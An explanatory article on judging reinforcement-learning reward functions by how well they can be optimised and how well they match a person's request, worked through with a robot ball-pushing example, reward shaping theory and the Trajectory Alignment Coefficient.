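# Optimisability and alignment as targets for evaluating reward functions

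## From a person's request to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as a simulated robot arm, acts in an environment. A reward function is a rule that gives each step a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise these scores. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat world champions at Go and others that control complex physical systems. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such successes to heavy engineering in each domain, including a reward function that closely captured the intended behaviour.

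Anyone who builds such a system therefore needs to evaluate a given reward function on both optimisability and alignment. Optimisability is how well a given learning algorithm, with a given training budget, can reach the goal that the reward function encodes. Alignment is how well the trained policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions), or the reward function itself, matches what the person wanted. A reward function can do well on one and fail completely on the other. For example, a reward for standing still is very easy to optimise but useless to somebody who wants a robot to walk.

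A person has an intent and puts some of it into words as a request. An engineer or a program turns the request into a reward function. A learning algorithm uses the reward function to train a policy, and the policy produces robot behaviour that the person can watch. The person knows the intent and sees the behaviour, but most people never look at the steps in between, and a fault there can be hard to locate from the outside.

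### How training uses a reward

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. The learning algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training alternates between running the current policy many times and changing it to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Simulators make this practical because they can run a thousand or more copies of the robot in parallel.

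The algorithm gets information about the purpose of the task only from the rewards, not from the person's words or the intent behind them.

A rollout is one recorded run of a policy. A success check is a yes-or-no test of whether a rollout reached the goal, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that pass it. The simplest reward function returns the result of the success check, such as 1 if the object is on the target and 0 otherwise. Engineers call such a reward sparse. It is short and hard to get wrong, but learning from it is slow because an untrained robot arm may flail for a very long time before it succeeds, and until then all its attempts score the same.

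A dense reward gives credit for partial progress. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, reproduces the code for a simulated task in which a robot arm pulls a cube onto a round target. The success check passes when the cube's centre is within 0.10 metres of the target's centre. The dense reward contains the term 1 − tanh(5*d*), where *d* is the distance from cube to target. This term is 0.24 at the cube's starting distance of 0.20 metres, 0.54 at the edge of the target and 0.90 at 0.02 metres from the centre, so any movement towards the centre increases it.

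The same code also rewards the arm for placing its gripper just behind the cube, and the distance term counts only while the gripper is within a centimetre of that spot. This reflects an engineer's guess about how to move the cube, which helps the robot learn but would be a hindrance if a user wanted the cube nudged from the side. Dense rewards contain many such guesses, and engineers accept them because dense rewards raise success rates so much. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 17% with sparse rewards and 74% with hand-written dense ones on twelve tabletop tasks, measured by the benchmark's own success check.

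### The Reward Design Problem

Lee and colleagues also give a formal statement of what a reward designer is trying to do. Their Reward Design Problem has five parts:

$$P = \langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{S} \rangle$$

Here 𝓘 is the set of possible instructions, which may be text, video or something else. 𝓔 is the set of environments, each with its observations, its available actions and its rules for how actions change the world. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer could choose from. 𝓛 stands for the learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. 𝓢 stands for the score function, which takes a policy and an instruction and returns a number for how well the policy's behaviour follows the instruction. Given one instruction *I*, one environment *E*, one learning algorithm *L* and one score function *S*,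 the designer looks for the reward function

$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} S(L(E, R), I)$$

The formula describes three steps, from the inside out: choosing a reward, training a policy on it, and comparing what the policy does with the instruction. The reward function appears only in the training step. The score function compares the policy with the instruction, not with the reward, so a policy that collects an enormous return while ignoring the instruction rightly gets a low score. A low score alone, though, isn't enough to tell whether the designer chose a bad reward or the algorithm failed to learn from a good one. To find out, someone has to read the reward function.

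This definition extends an older one by Singh and colleagues, which *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapted to rewards written as code. The older definition has a fitness function *F* in place of *S*. *F* takes a policy and returns its true quality, and the designer can query it but not optimise it directly. Because the instruction is not an input to *F*, somebody must fix the standard of success in advance. This suits a benchmark, where the task never changes, but works much less well for a person's new request, which has no fitness function yet.

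Putting *S* in a formula does not supply one either. In practice, a person or a language model rates videos, or a few lines of code check where an object ended up, and these methods can give different results for the same policy.

### Where reward functions come from

The oldest source of reward functions is an engineer who writes a rule by hand, trains a policy, watches what happens and adjusts the rule. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal.

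Another option is to learn the reward from human comparisons. People watch pairs of rollouts and pick the one they prefer, and an algorithm then fits a reward function that makes those choices as likely as possible. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

so a one-point advantage in reward corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Nobody has to write down a rule, which is the attraction. But a choice between two videos carries no explanation. If the preferred rollout was both slower and safer, the data fit a reward for slowness as well as a reward for safety. The method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people attach an optional reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions", and uses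 the text in training. (A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons.)

More recently, researchers have had language models write the reward as code from a description of the task. The code takes little compute to run, and people can read and edit it. Before Eureka, language models filled in templates and set the parameters of ready-made reward components. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built on GPT-4, let the model write free-form programs and used it as part of a search.

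The search starts with GPT-4 writing 16 candidate reward functions from a task description and the environment's source code, with any existing reward code removed. Some candidates crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment Ma and colleagues tested. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on each working candidate, and the fitness function *F* scores each policy. The system keeps the reward whose policy scored best and produces a text summary of its training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists the value of every reward component at intermediate points in training, along with the fitness score. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 modified versions of the winning reward, for example by rescaling a term, changing its mathematical form or adding a new one. The search stops after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran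 it five times per environment, for up to 400 candidate rewards per task.

The summary matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show what to change. A list of components can show, for example, that a penalty stays constant throughout training, which makes it a natural candidate to rescale or remove. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Later systems changed parts of the method. Tayal and colleagues describe CARD, which revises the code using recorded trajectories without retraining each time, and other systems that use offline data or video demonstrations.

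The 83% figure is based on *F*, which the benchmarks supplied. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, *F* was a plain success check. Eureka searches for rewards whose policies do well on *F*. This helps when *F* captures what a person wants, but if *F* leaves something out, nothing in the selection step favours a reward that includes it.

### A ball, a target and a new request

Suppose a simulated robot arm has learned to push a ball onto a round target on a table. The user watches a video and says, "Move to the right, one target's width". The request comes from Srivastava and colleagues, whose system writes reward code from remarks like this one. The reward function used to train the robot is now the prior reward, which a new reward will edit or replace.

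The ball in the pushing task has a radius of 0.06 metres. This example assumes the target has a radius of 0.10 metres, like the one in the cube task, so it is 0.20 metres wide. The prior reward function rewards bringing the ball close to the target's centre, and its success check passes when the ball's centre is within 0.10 metres of that point. On a literal reading of the request, the ball should now come to rest 0.20 metres to the right of the target's centre. A language model has to write a reward function and a matching success check for that goal.

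The code that Srivastava and colleagues print beside this request does something slightly different. It shifts the goal by the target's radius plus the ball's radius, here 0.16 metres, so the ball would sit just outside the target, touching its edge as seen from above. Neither the code nor the request's wording is enough to tell whether this is a mistake. If the user wanted the ball beside the target and used "one target's width" loosely, 0.16 metres is arguably the better answer. If the user meant a measured distance, the ball stops 4 centimetres short.

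### Where the chain breaks

The request can misstate the intent. People say less than they mean and leave the rest to context. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) studies this with flight bookings. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has revealed a preference about airlines, but even if that flight is expensive, an assistant should stay unsure whether the customer likes expensive flights. In the ball example, the user may be facing the robot, so that the user's right is the robot's left. Or the user may want the ball out of the way of something and have wrongly guessed that one width is enough. The user can then get what they said but not what they wanted, even if every later link works perfectly.

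The reward can misstate the request, for example by getting a direction wrong. In one of the scenes that Srivastava and colleagues use, positive values on the left-right axis point to the viewer's right, and in another they point left, so a line of code that is correct in the first scene sends the ball the wrong way in the second. Errors can also be less clear-cut. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a walking task, and the researchers deliberately used it without revision. The reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although the task treats neither as a fault. It also rewarded the robot for not advancing, and training had to cancel out part of this reward before the robot could make progress. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) attributes other errors to simulators that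 expose no variable for an important aspect of the task. The generated code can then be precise and still miss the intended behaviour.

Training can also fall short of the goal in the reward. Even if the language model correctly places the goal 0.20 metres to the right, the robot may never get the ball there. The ball may roll past, the reward may give too little guidance early on, or the training budget may run out. Ma and colleagues stress that whether training succeeds depends on the learning algorithm as much as on the reward, and that the same reward can perform very differently when only the algorithm's settings change. A claim about optimisability therefore has to name the algorithm and the budget.

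Suppose the language model that wrote the new reward also wrote the success check, as in Srivastava and colleagues' system. If it confused left with right, both contain the error, and a policy that puts the ball 0.20 metres to the left in 95 of 100 rollouts passes the check 95 times. If the user said "right" and meant the robot's right, a policy that follows the user's words can also score 95%. If the goal is in the correct place but the ball reaches it in only 10 of 100 rollouts, the success rate drops to 10%. Of the three breaks, a success rate therefore reveals only the failure of training to reach the goal in the reward.

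## What a success rate says about a reward

Optimisability depends on the learning algorithm and the training budget as well as on the reward's code, and a formula makes this exact.

Take a reward function *R* and treat the goal it encodes as a yes-or-no test $g_R$ of a rollout. The optimisability of *R* is the probability that a rollout reaches this goal after training:

$$O(R \mid L, b, E) = \Pr\left[\, g_R(\tau) = 1 \,\right], \qquad \tau \sim L(E, R, b)$$

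Here *L* is the learning algorithm with all its settings, *b* is the training budget, *E* is the environment and τ is a rollout of the policy that training produces. The probability covers randomness in both training and the rollout, since two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies. The formula does not include the person's request.

Srivastava and colleagues define optimisability in words, as the suitability of a reward for the learning algorithm, and estimate it from the success rate on evaluation rollouts. They fix the algorithm's settings in advance for each environment rather than tuning them for each reward, so a low rate may reflect the settings. It may also reflect too little training. Lee and colleagues train for 50 million simulation steps on tabletop tasks but only 10 million on humanoid ones, so a reward with a low success rate on the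 humanoid may just need more steps. They also allow training to start from the best policy of the previous round, and a reward that is hard to learn from scratch can be easy for a robot that already does most of the task.

Srivastava and colleagues keep the policy from the point in training with the highest success rate, and this selection can inflate the estimate. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 50% throughout training, and an evaluator tests it with 10 rollouts at each of 20 points. The chance that at least one test gives 80% or more is about two in three. Testing the chosen policy on fresh rollouts would remove this bias.

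### Who wrote the success check

Papers use "success rate" for results on three kinds of check: one written along with the reward, one supplied by a benchmark, and the requester's own criterion.

Srivastava and colleagues' prompt requires the language model to write both the reward and the check for success. One function computes the dense reward, and another examines the state of the simulation and returns a list of facts, one of which must be labelled "success". The prompt also requires a bonus, worth about a quarter of the reward available up to that point, whenever the "success" entry is true. Training therefore pushes the policy directly towards passing a test written by the system being evaluated.

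The model also sets how strict the test is. If it writes a tolerance of 0.30 metres for a ball that starts 0.20 metres from the goal, the check passes before the robot moves. If two systems receive the same request and each writes its own check, success rates of 95% and 60% come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

A self-written check can still catch some faults. Srivastava and colleagues' prompts warn the model about rewards that reach their maximum once the robot is "near" a position when the check requires it to be "at" the position. The robot then gains nothing by covering the remaining distance, so the success rate is low. But Tayal and colleagues say that reward code written from verbal feedback must compile, run and accurately reflect the original intent. A high success rate on a self-written check is evidence that the code runs and that an algorithm can learn from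 it, but not that the code reflects the intent.

Lee and colleagues measure success with the yes-or-no indicator that comes with each benchmark, such as whether an object is within a set distance of its target. The indicator exists before the reward does, and whoever writes the reward cannot alter it, so all rewards can be compared fairly on the same test. However, the success rate no longer isolates optimisability, because a low rate can also come from a reward with a different goal. Lee and colleagues also point out that the indicator records only whether the task was completed, not how.

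The requester's own criterion is the only one of these tied directly to their intent. Srivastava and colleagues treat it as an unknown function that can change with every request. Nobody can write it down beforehand, so learning its value means showing the person a video and asking. The answers are noisy, and a person cannot rate thousands of videos during training.

A policy's success rate depends on how success is judged. With the code that places the ball's goal 0.16 metres to the right of the target's centre, a policy that puts the ball there in 95 of 100 rollouts scores 95% on the check written with that code. All 95 rollouts fail the original task's check, because the ball's centre is outside the target. The user might be satisfied with all 95, or with none if they meant a measured distance of 0.20 metres.

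### Low success, satisfied user

A high success rate can go with an unhappy user, as with the ball pushed the wrong way. Srivastava and colleagues report a case where the user was satisfied with a policy whose success rate was 0. The user asked the robot to "push the ball on the table next to the bin" rather than pick it up and place it, and chose a policy that pushed the ball gently towards the bin but never got it to the goal. Policies with high success rates were available, but they picked the ball up.

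Srivastava and colleagues trace this to several causes. The reward used one exact point as the goal, because a point is typically easier to optimise than a region, but this point was hard to reach by pushing. The reward encouraged a closed gripper, which should have discouraged picking the ball up, but the bonus for success outweighed the penalty for opening the gripper. The request also didn't make clear that the user cared more about the push than about where the ball ended up.

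The check matched the user's priorities poorly, and a policy that failed it came closer to what the user wanted, so this isn't a case of a faithful reward that was too hard to learn. Comparing two rewards that have the same goal and differ only in how they guide the agent is a cleaner way to separate a reward's goal from the difficulty of learning it.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding extra reward to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, for example a higher number the closer the ball is to its goal. Each move from a state *s* to a state *s′* then earns, on top of the original reward,

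$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run that starts in state $s_0$, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every later potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains. The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays as it was. (In a task that ends, the same cancellation works if the final state has a potential of zero.)

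Suppose Φ is the distance term from the cube task, 1 − tanh(5*d*), and γ is 0.99. Rolling the ball from 0.20 to 0.10 metres from the goal adds 0.294 to the reward, and rolling it back subtracts 0.302, so a round trip slightly reduces the total. If the designer rewarded the approach without penalising the retreat, the robot could roll the ball back and forth forever and collect the extra reward each time. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that are not potential-based.

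Many dense rewards add the distance term itself at every step, which is not potential-based either. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. If the robot keeps the ball 0.11 metres from the centre, just outside the target, it receives about 0.5 per step, or about 32 over 100 steps after discounting. It would therefore get a higher return by keeping the ball there than by finishing the task.

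*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from the linear rescaling familiar from utility theory, may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can change the speed of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora considered learners that estimate the return to expect from each action in each state, called a Q-value. Training these learners with the shaping reward produces the same updates as removing it and starting the Q-values at the potential, so the potential acts as an initial guess. A good guess sends the agent towards the goal early, but a bad one sends it elsewhere until experience corrects the estimates.

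Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, respond differently to shaping. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proved that shaping has no effect on their average update and can make individual updates noisier. The average stays the same because, by the cancellation above, the extra reward from any moment on sums to minus the potential of the current state, whichever action the agent takes there. A potential that speeds up one algorithm can therefore have no effect on another, or slow it down. The shaped and unshaped rewards have the same optimal policies whichever algorithm is used, so a gap between their success rates is no evidence that either is better aligned.

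Frequent rewards don't guarantee fast learning either. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a reward of −1 in every state except the goal. This reward is dense, but all failed attempts of the same length get the same score, so the scores don't show which attempt came closest to the goal.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Potential-based shaping keeps the designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argued that a limited agent may serve its designer better with a reward that differs from the designer's objective. Their framework is the older definition that Lee and colleagues extended, with a fitness function *F* that scores the agent's whole history. For an agent *A* and a distribution of environments, the optimal reward is

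$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate rewards and *h* is the history that the agent produces while learning from *r* in an environment drawn from the distribution. Because the agent is part of the definition, the best reward for one agent may not be the best for another.

Singh and colleagues' first experiment put an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The most obvious kind of reward, positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and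 −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst, which the fitness function ignored. Every other reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive backfired because they kept the agent from eating often enough.

In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave the agent reward for opening boxes even when they were empty, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food arrived. An agent with a purely fitness-based reward had to start learning to open boxes at that point.

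The learning algorithm in both experiments converges to an optimal policy for its reward if it has unlimited time, so the extra terms help because a lifetime is finite. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested limits other than a finite lifetime. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, and its designer wants it to eat as many as possible. In one experiment, the bird saw a worm only when it was on the same square. With the designer's own objective as its reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. The best reward in the search put most of its weight on actions the bird had not taken recently, and with that reward the bird ate one worm every 13 steps. An agent that could keep track of the places it had already searched ate one every 9.

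In another experiment the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A reward that differed from the designer's objective helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward did better than the designer's objective.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers had a fitness function that could score any candidate reward. They kept the thirst penalty because it raised fitness. A user's new request comes with no such function, so a reward that departs from the request might help learning or might be a mistake. Reading the code may not settle which, since a reader who compared the thirst penalty with the designer's objective could easily take it for an error. Gupta and colleagues' method addresses this by scoring every mix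 of rewards on the designer's primary reward alone, and it can reduce the weight of a harmful extra reward to zero, but it still needs a primary reward that someone trusts.

### Four rewards for one request

The table takes the ball request literally and gives one reward for each combination of optimisability and alignment. Alignment here means the alignment of the reward function itself. "Easy" and "hard" describe optimisation with a standard algorithm, an untrained starting policy and a budget that was enough for the original task. The placements are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

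| | Aligned with the request | Not aligned with the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to optimise** | A dense reward that rises as the ball approaches the point 0.20 m to the right of the target's centre | The prior reward, unchanged, which rises as the ball approaches the target's centre |
| **Hard to optimise** | 1 if the ball comes to rest within 1 cm of the point 0.20 m to the right, otherwise 0 | 1 if the ball comes to rest within 1 cm of the point 0.20 m to the left, otherwise 0 |

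If each reward came with its own matching check, both easy rewards would have high success rates and both hard ones would have rates near zero. The rates would distinguish the rows of the table but not the columns, which someone can only tell apart by reading the code or asking the user.

A reward can also move to another row without any change to its code. For example, if training starts from the old policy, which already pushes the ball accurately, the ball may overshoot to the right often enough for the robot to learn from the sparse reward in the bottom left cell.

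### Is optimisability only an engineering problem?

One objection to evaluating optimisability is that better algorithms and larger budgets will make it irrelevant, so an evaluator should ask only whether the reward encodes the right goal. The worm experiments give this some support, since a special reward lost its advantage once the bird could plan far enough ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without computational limits never need a reward that differs from the designer's.

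But a user is limited to the algorithm and training budget available today. If the robot fails after training on a perfectly faithful reward, the user has no working policy and cannot tell from the video that the reward was right. Lee and colleagues' comparison of sparse and dense rewards shows how large this problem can be. Their sparse reward was the benchmark's own success check, so it encoded the right goal by the benchmark's standard, yet policies trained on it succeeded far less often than those trained on the hand-written dense rewards.

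Making a reward easier to learn can also change what the robot learns to do. Srivastava and colleagues' system uses exact points as goals to make learning easier, and in the bin example this put the goal where the robot could hardly push the ball. Other adjustments are harmless or even necessary. When a user wants the robot to go slower, the prompts specify a fixed speed limit, because a penalty on all movement would make the robot stall.

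Difficulty in training can limit which requests are tested. Srivastava and colleagues told the people giving requests to avoid asking the robot to release an object in continuous-control tasks, because releasing is hard to learn. They accepted some requests that broke their rules, but a success rate measured this way mostly covers requests they already thought the robot could learn.

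## What it means for a reward or a policy to match intent

Researchers use "alignment" for at least four measurements. Two of them, satisfaction and regret, describe the policy, while semantic match and agreement in ranking describe the reward function. A reward or its policy can do well on one measurement and badly on another, so a claim of alignment means little unless researchers say which one they used.

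### Four measurements of alignment

Satisfaction is the requester's own rating of a rollout against the request. Srivastava and colleagues collect it with survey questions about videos of the trained robot. It can reflect wishes the person never stated, as with the user who cared more about a gentle push than about where the ball ended up. But it covers only the rollouts the person watched, and a low rating does not show what went wrong. If training fails on a reward with exactly the requested goal, satisfaction is low even though the semantic match is perfect.

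Semantic match means that the goal written in the reward function is the goal stated in the request. A person or a language model judges it by reading the reward, without watching the robot. For "Move to the right, one target's width", the reader checks that the goal is on the correct side, that the distance is 0.20 metres and that the code measures it from the correct point. This check can't catch a request that misstates the intent, because it compares the code with the user's words. A reader may also recognise the correct goal but miss how the terms of the reward add up. The dense reward that favoured keeping the ball just outside the target states the correct goal but ranks an unfinished rollout above a finished one.

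Agreement in ranking catches this kind of fault. An evaluator asks the person to rank several rollouts, adds up the reward each rollout earned, and compares that ranking with the order of the totals. The test covers the whole reward and doesn't require training a policy. However, it gives little evidence about rollouts unlike those compared, and none about whether an algorithm can learn from the reward. A sparse reward for reaching the requested point never ranks a miss above a hit, yet a robot trained on it may never get the ball there.

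Regret is how much true value a policy loses against the best available policy. If $J^{*}(\pi)$ is the average return of policy π under the person's true objective, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J^{*}(\pi') - J^{*}(\pi)$$

Regret averages over everything the policy does, whether or not anyone is watching, and theorems about imperfect rewards usually bound it. It is also the hardest of the four to obtain, because a new request doesn't come with a written true objective. Low regret does not imply a good semantic match, as the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' grid world showed.

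### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned agreement in ranking into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is an application of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. The evaluator goes through every pair of rollouts that the person compared and checks which of the two earned the higher return under the reward function. The coefficient is

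$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The person need not compare every pair, but the formula assumes that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

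This example compares four rollouts for the ball request. In rollout A, the ball stops 0.20 metres to the right of the target's centre, as the user literally asked. It stops 0.16 metres to the right in B, at the centre in C, and 0.20 metres to the left in D. The user ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. For simplicity, each reward depends only on how close the ball stops to that reward's goal. The table shows which rollout in each pair ranks higher.

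| Pair | User | Prior reward (goal at the centre) | New reward (goal 0.16 m to the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B |
| A and C | A | C | A |
| A and D | A | tie | A |
| B and C | B | C | B |
| B and D | B | B | B |
| C and D | C | C | C |

The prior reward agrees with the user on two pairs, disagrees on three and ties on one, so its coefficient is

$$\frac{2 - 3}{\sqrt{(2 + 3 + 1)(2 + 3 + 0)}} = \frac{-1}{\sqrt{30}} \approx -0.18$$

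The reward with its goal at 0.16 metres agrees on five pairs and disagrees on one, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A reward with its goal at 0.20 metres would score 1.

Muslimani and colleagues work through a driving example that also comes to 0.67. A safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The fourth option is a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this policy above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked than risk the crash. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs.

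The driving reward and the ball reward get the same coefficient, but the ball reward's fault is more serious. The driving reward still ranks the safe drive first, as the person does. The ball reward ranks the wrong rollout first, so a perfectly trained policy would stop the ball 4 centimetres short of the requested point. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so it doesn't show whether the disagreement is at the top of the ranking, where a well-trained policy will end up.

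The driving example also shows why it can matter to compare policies as well as single rollouts. Without the risky policy, the reward ranks the safe drive, the parked car and the crash exactly as the person does, which gives a coefficient of 1. But the crash penalty is too small. It would have to be greater than 90 to place the risky policy below the parked car, and ranking the three single rollouts could not reveal that.

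Potential-based shaping changes neither the optimal policies nor the coefficient, provided that the rollouts in each comparison share the same distribution of starting states. This condition is needed because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. If the potential is the distance term from the cube task, a rollout that starts 0.20 metres from the goal loses 0.24, and one that starts 0.02 metres away loses 0.90. This difference could reverse a comparison between them without any change in how well the robot behaved.

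Someone also has to decide which rollouts to rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a mixture of clearly different behaviours, and took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high returns. They scored 54 reward functions on sets of 12 rollouts and on a set of 1,200, and the scores from the small sets had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from the large one. With 25 rollouts, the correlation rose to 0.93. These figures come from one small grid world, which has far fewer ways to go wrong than a robot arm.

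### Choosing a reward with and without the score

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning, using a 4 × 4 version of Singh and colleagues' world of hunger and thirst. Participants read the rules, took a short quiz and played the game. They then acted as engineers for a domain expert, and could study videos of 12 rollouts and the expert's ranking of them. In each round they chose which of two reward functions better reflected the expert's preferences.

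Every participant completed four rounds under each of three conditions. In one, they saw only the rewards, the ranking and the videos. In another, they also saw each reward's coefficient, and in the third, they saw the coefficient and a plot of where the two rankings differed. A choice was correct if agents trained with the chosen reward spent more time without hunger than agents trained with the alternative, averaged over three learning algorithms with various settings.

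On average, participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot. Guessing would give 50%, and six of the 11 participants did no better than that with only the rewards. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient (1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.19 without it). They took about half as long on average with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excludes what an expert would need to produce the ranking.

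The figure of 0.65 suggests that semantic match is hard to judge by reading a reward. Each reward had only four numbers and the readers were researchers, yet many couldn't tell which reward would train the better agent. Three participants did make every choice correctly from the rewards alone, so reading can work, but it may be harder with reward code for a robot arm, which is much longer.

The study is weaker evidence about intent, because the ranking came from the task's own metric rather than from an expert. The same metric decided which choices were correct. A real person's ranking could be inconsistent or could leave out something they care about. The two rewards also differed greatly in 11 of the 12 pairs, where one trained agents that averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per episode and the other trained agents that averaged about 30 to 52. It is still unclear whether the coefficient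 helps when both rewards look reasonable. Because the correct reward was also the one that trained better agents, the results don't separate alignment from optimisability.

### Building the reward from a person's preferences

The coefficient scores an existing reward. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (August 2026), Shi and Knox proposed a way for non-experts to build a reward from their own preferences. They call a reward human-aligned if it ranks rollouts consistently with a given preference ordering.

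The process starts with a list of objectives in plain language. The designer asks why each objective matters, and repeats the question until the answer is a fundamental objective. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

This usually produces more variables than the reward needs. The designer diagrams which variables cause which others and gives each variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if the reward includes it or if all of its direct causes are covered. Shi and Knox prove that finding the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything important is equivalent to a well-known network-flow problem that computers can solve quickly.

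The reward is a weighted sum of the selected variables, $R(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, and the person's answers to "would you rather" questions determine the weights. For example, suppose a traveller would pay $5 to save ten minutes but not to save four. A minute is then worth between $0.50 and $1.25 to them. The algorithm picks each question so that the answer cuts the remaining range roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to *n* log κ, where κ depends on *n* and on the precision the designer wants.

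An engineer who writes dense rewards by hand has to guess how to trade off their terms. The framework reduces this guesswork by getting the trade-offs from the person. It also favours terms that describe outcomes over terms that describe how to reach them, such as the cube task's reward for placing the gripper behind the cube. However, the causal step can undo some of this because it allows a cause to stand in for an outcome. For example, speed affects collisions, but rewarding slow driving is not the same as rewarding collision avoidance.

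Shi and Knox offer only theory, with no experiments on users or trained policies. Each question concerns only weights that all the earlier answers allow, so the answers can never contradict each other. They present this as an advantage, but it also means that a contradiction can never reveal a mistaken answer. If the traveller misreads one question, the algorithm discards their true weights and continues. The measurable variables can also be poor substitutes. One example in the framework measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, which would barely register a slow scrape along a parked car.

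### Is the requester's satisfaction the final measure?

If a person asks for something, watches the result and is happy with it, it can seem pointless to ask whether the policy was really aligned. The argument for treating satisfaction as final rests on four premises:

1. The requester is the authority on what they wanted.
2. The rollouts they watch give a fair picture of what the policy does.
3. They want the same thing when they rate the policy as when they made the request.
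4. Their rating depends on how well the behaviour serves them, not on how convincing it looks.

The requester's authority to judge what matches their intent is hard to dispute for a task like pushing a ball on a table. No benchmark could show that the user who preferred the gentle push was wrong. That authority is easier to dispute when the behaviour affects other people, who made no request and give no rating.

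A few videos reliably show only what happens often. If a driving policy crashes in one of ten rollouts, a person who watches three independent rollouts has a 73% chance of seeing no crash (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). They may well be satisfied with the policy, even though they would prefer a car that stays parked if they knew the crash rate. For a policy that fails in 5% of rollouts, they would have to watch 59 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In such a case, satisfaction and regret are both high, because regret also depends on the rollouts the person did not see.

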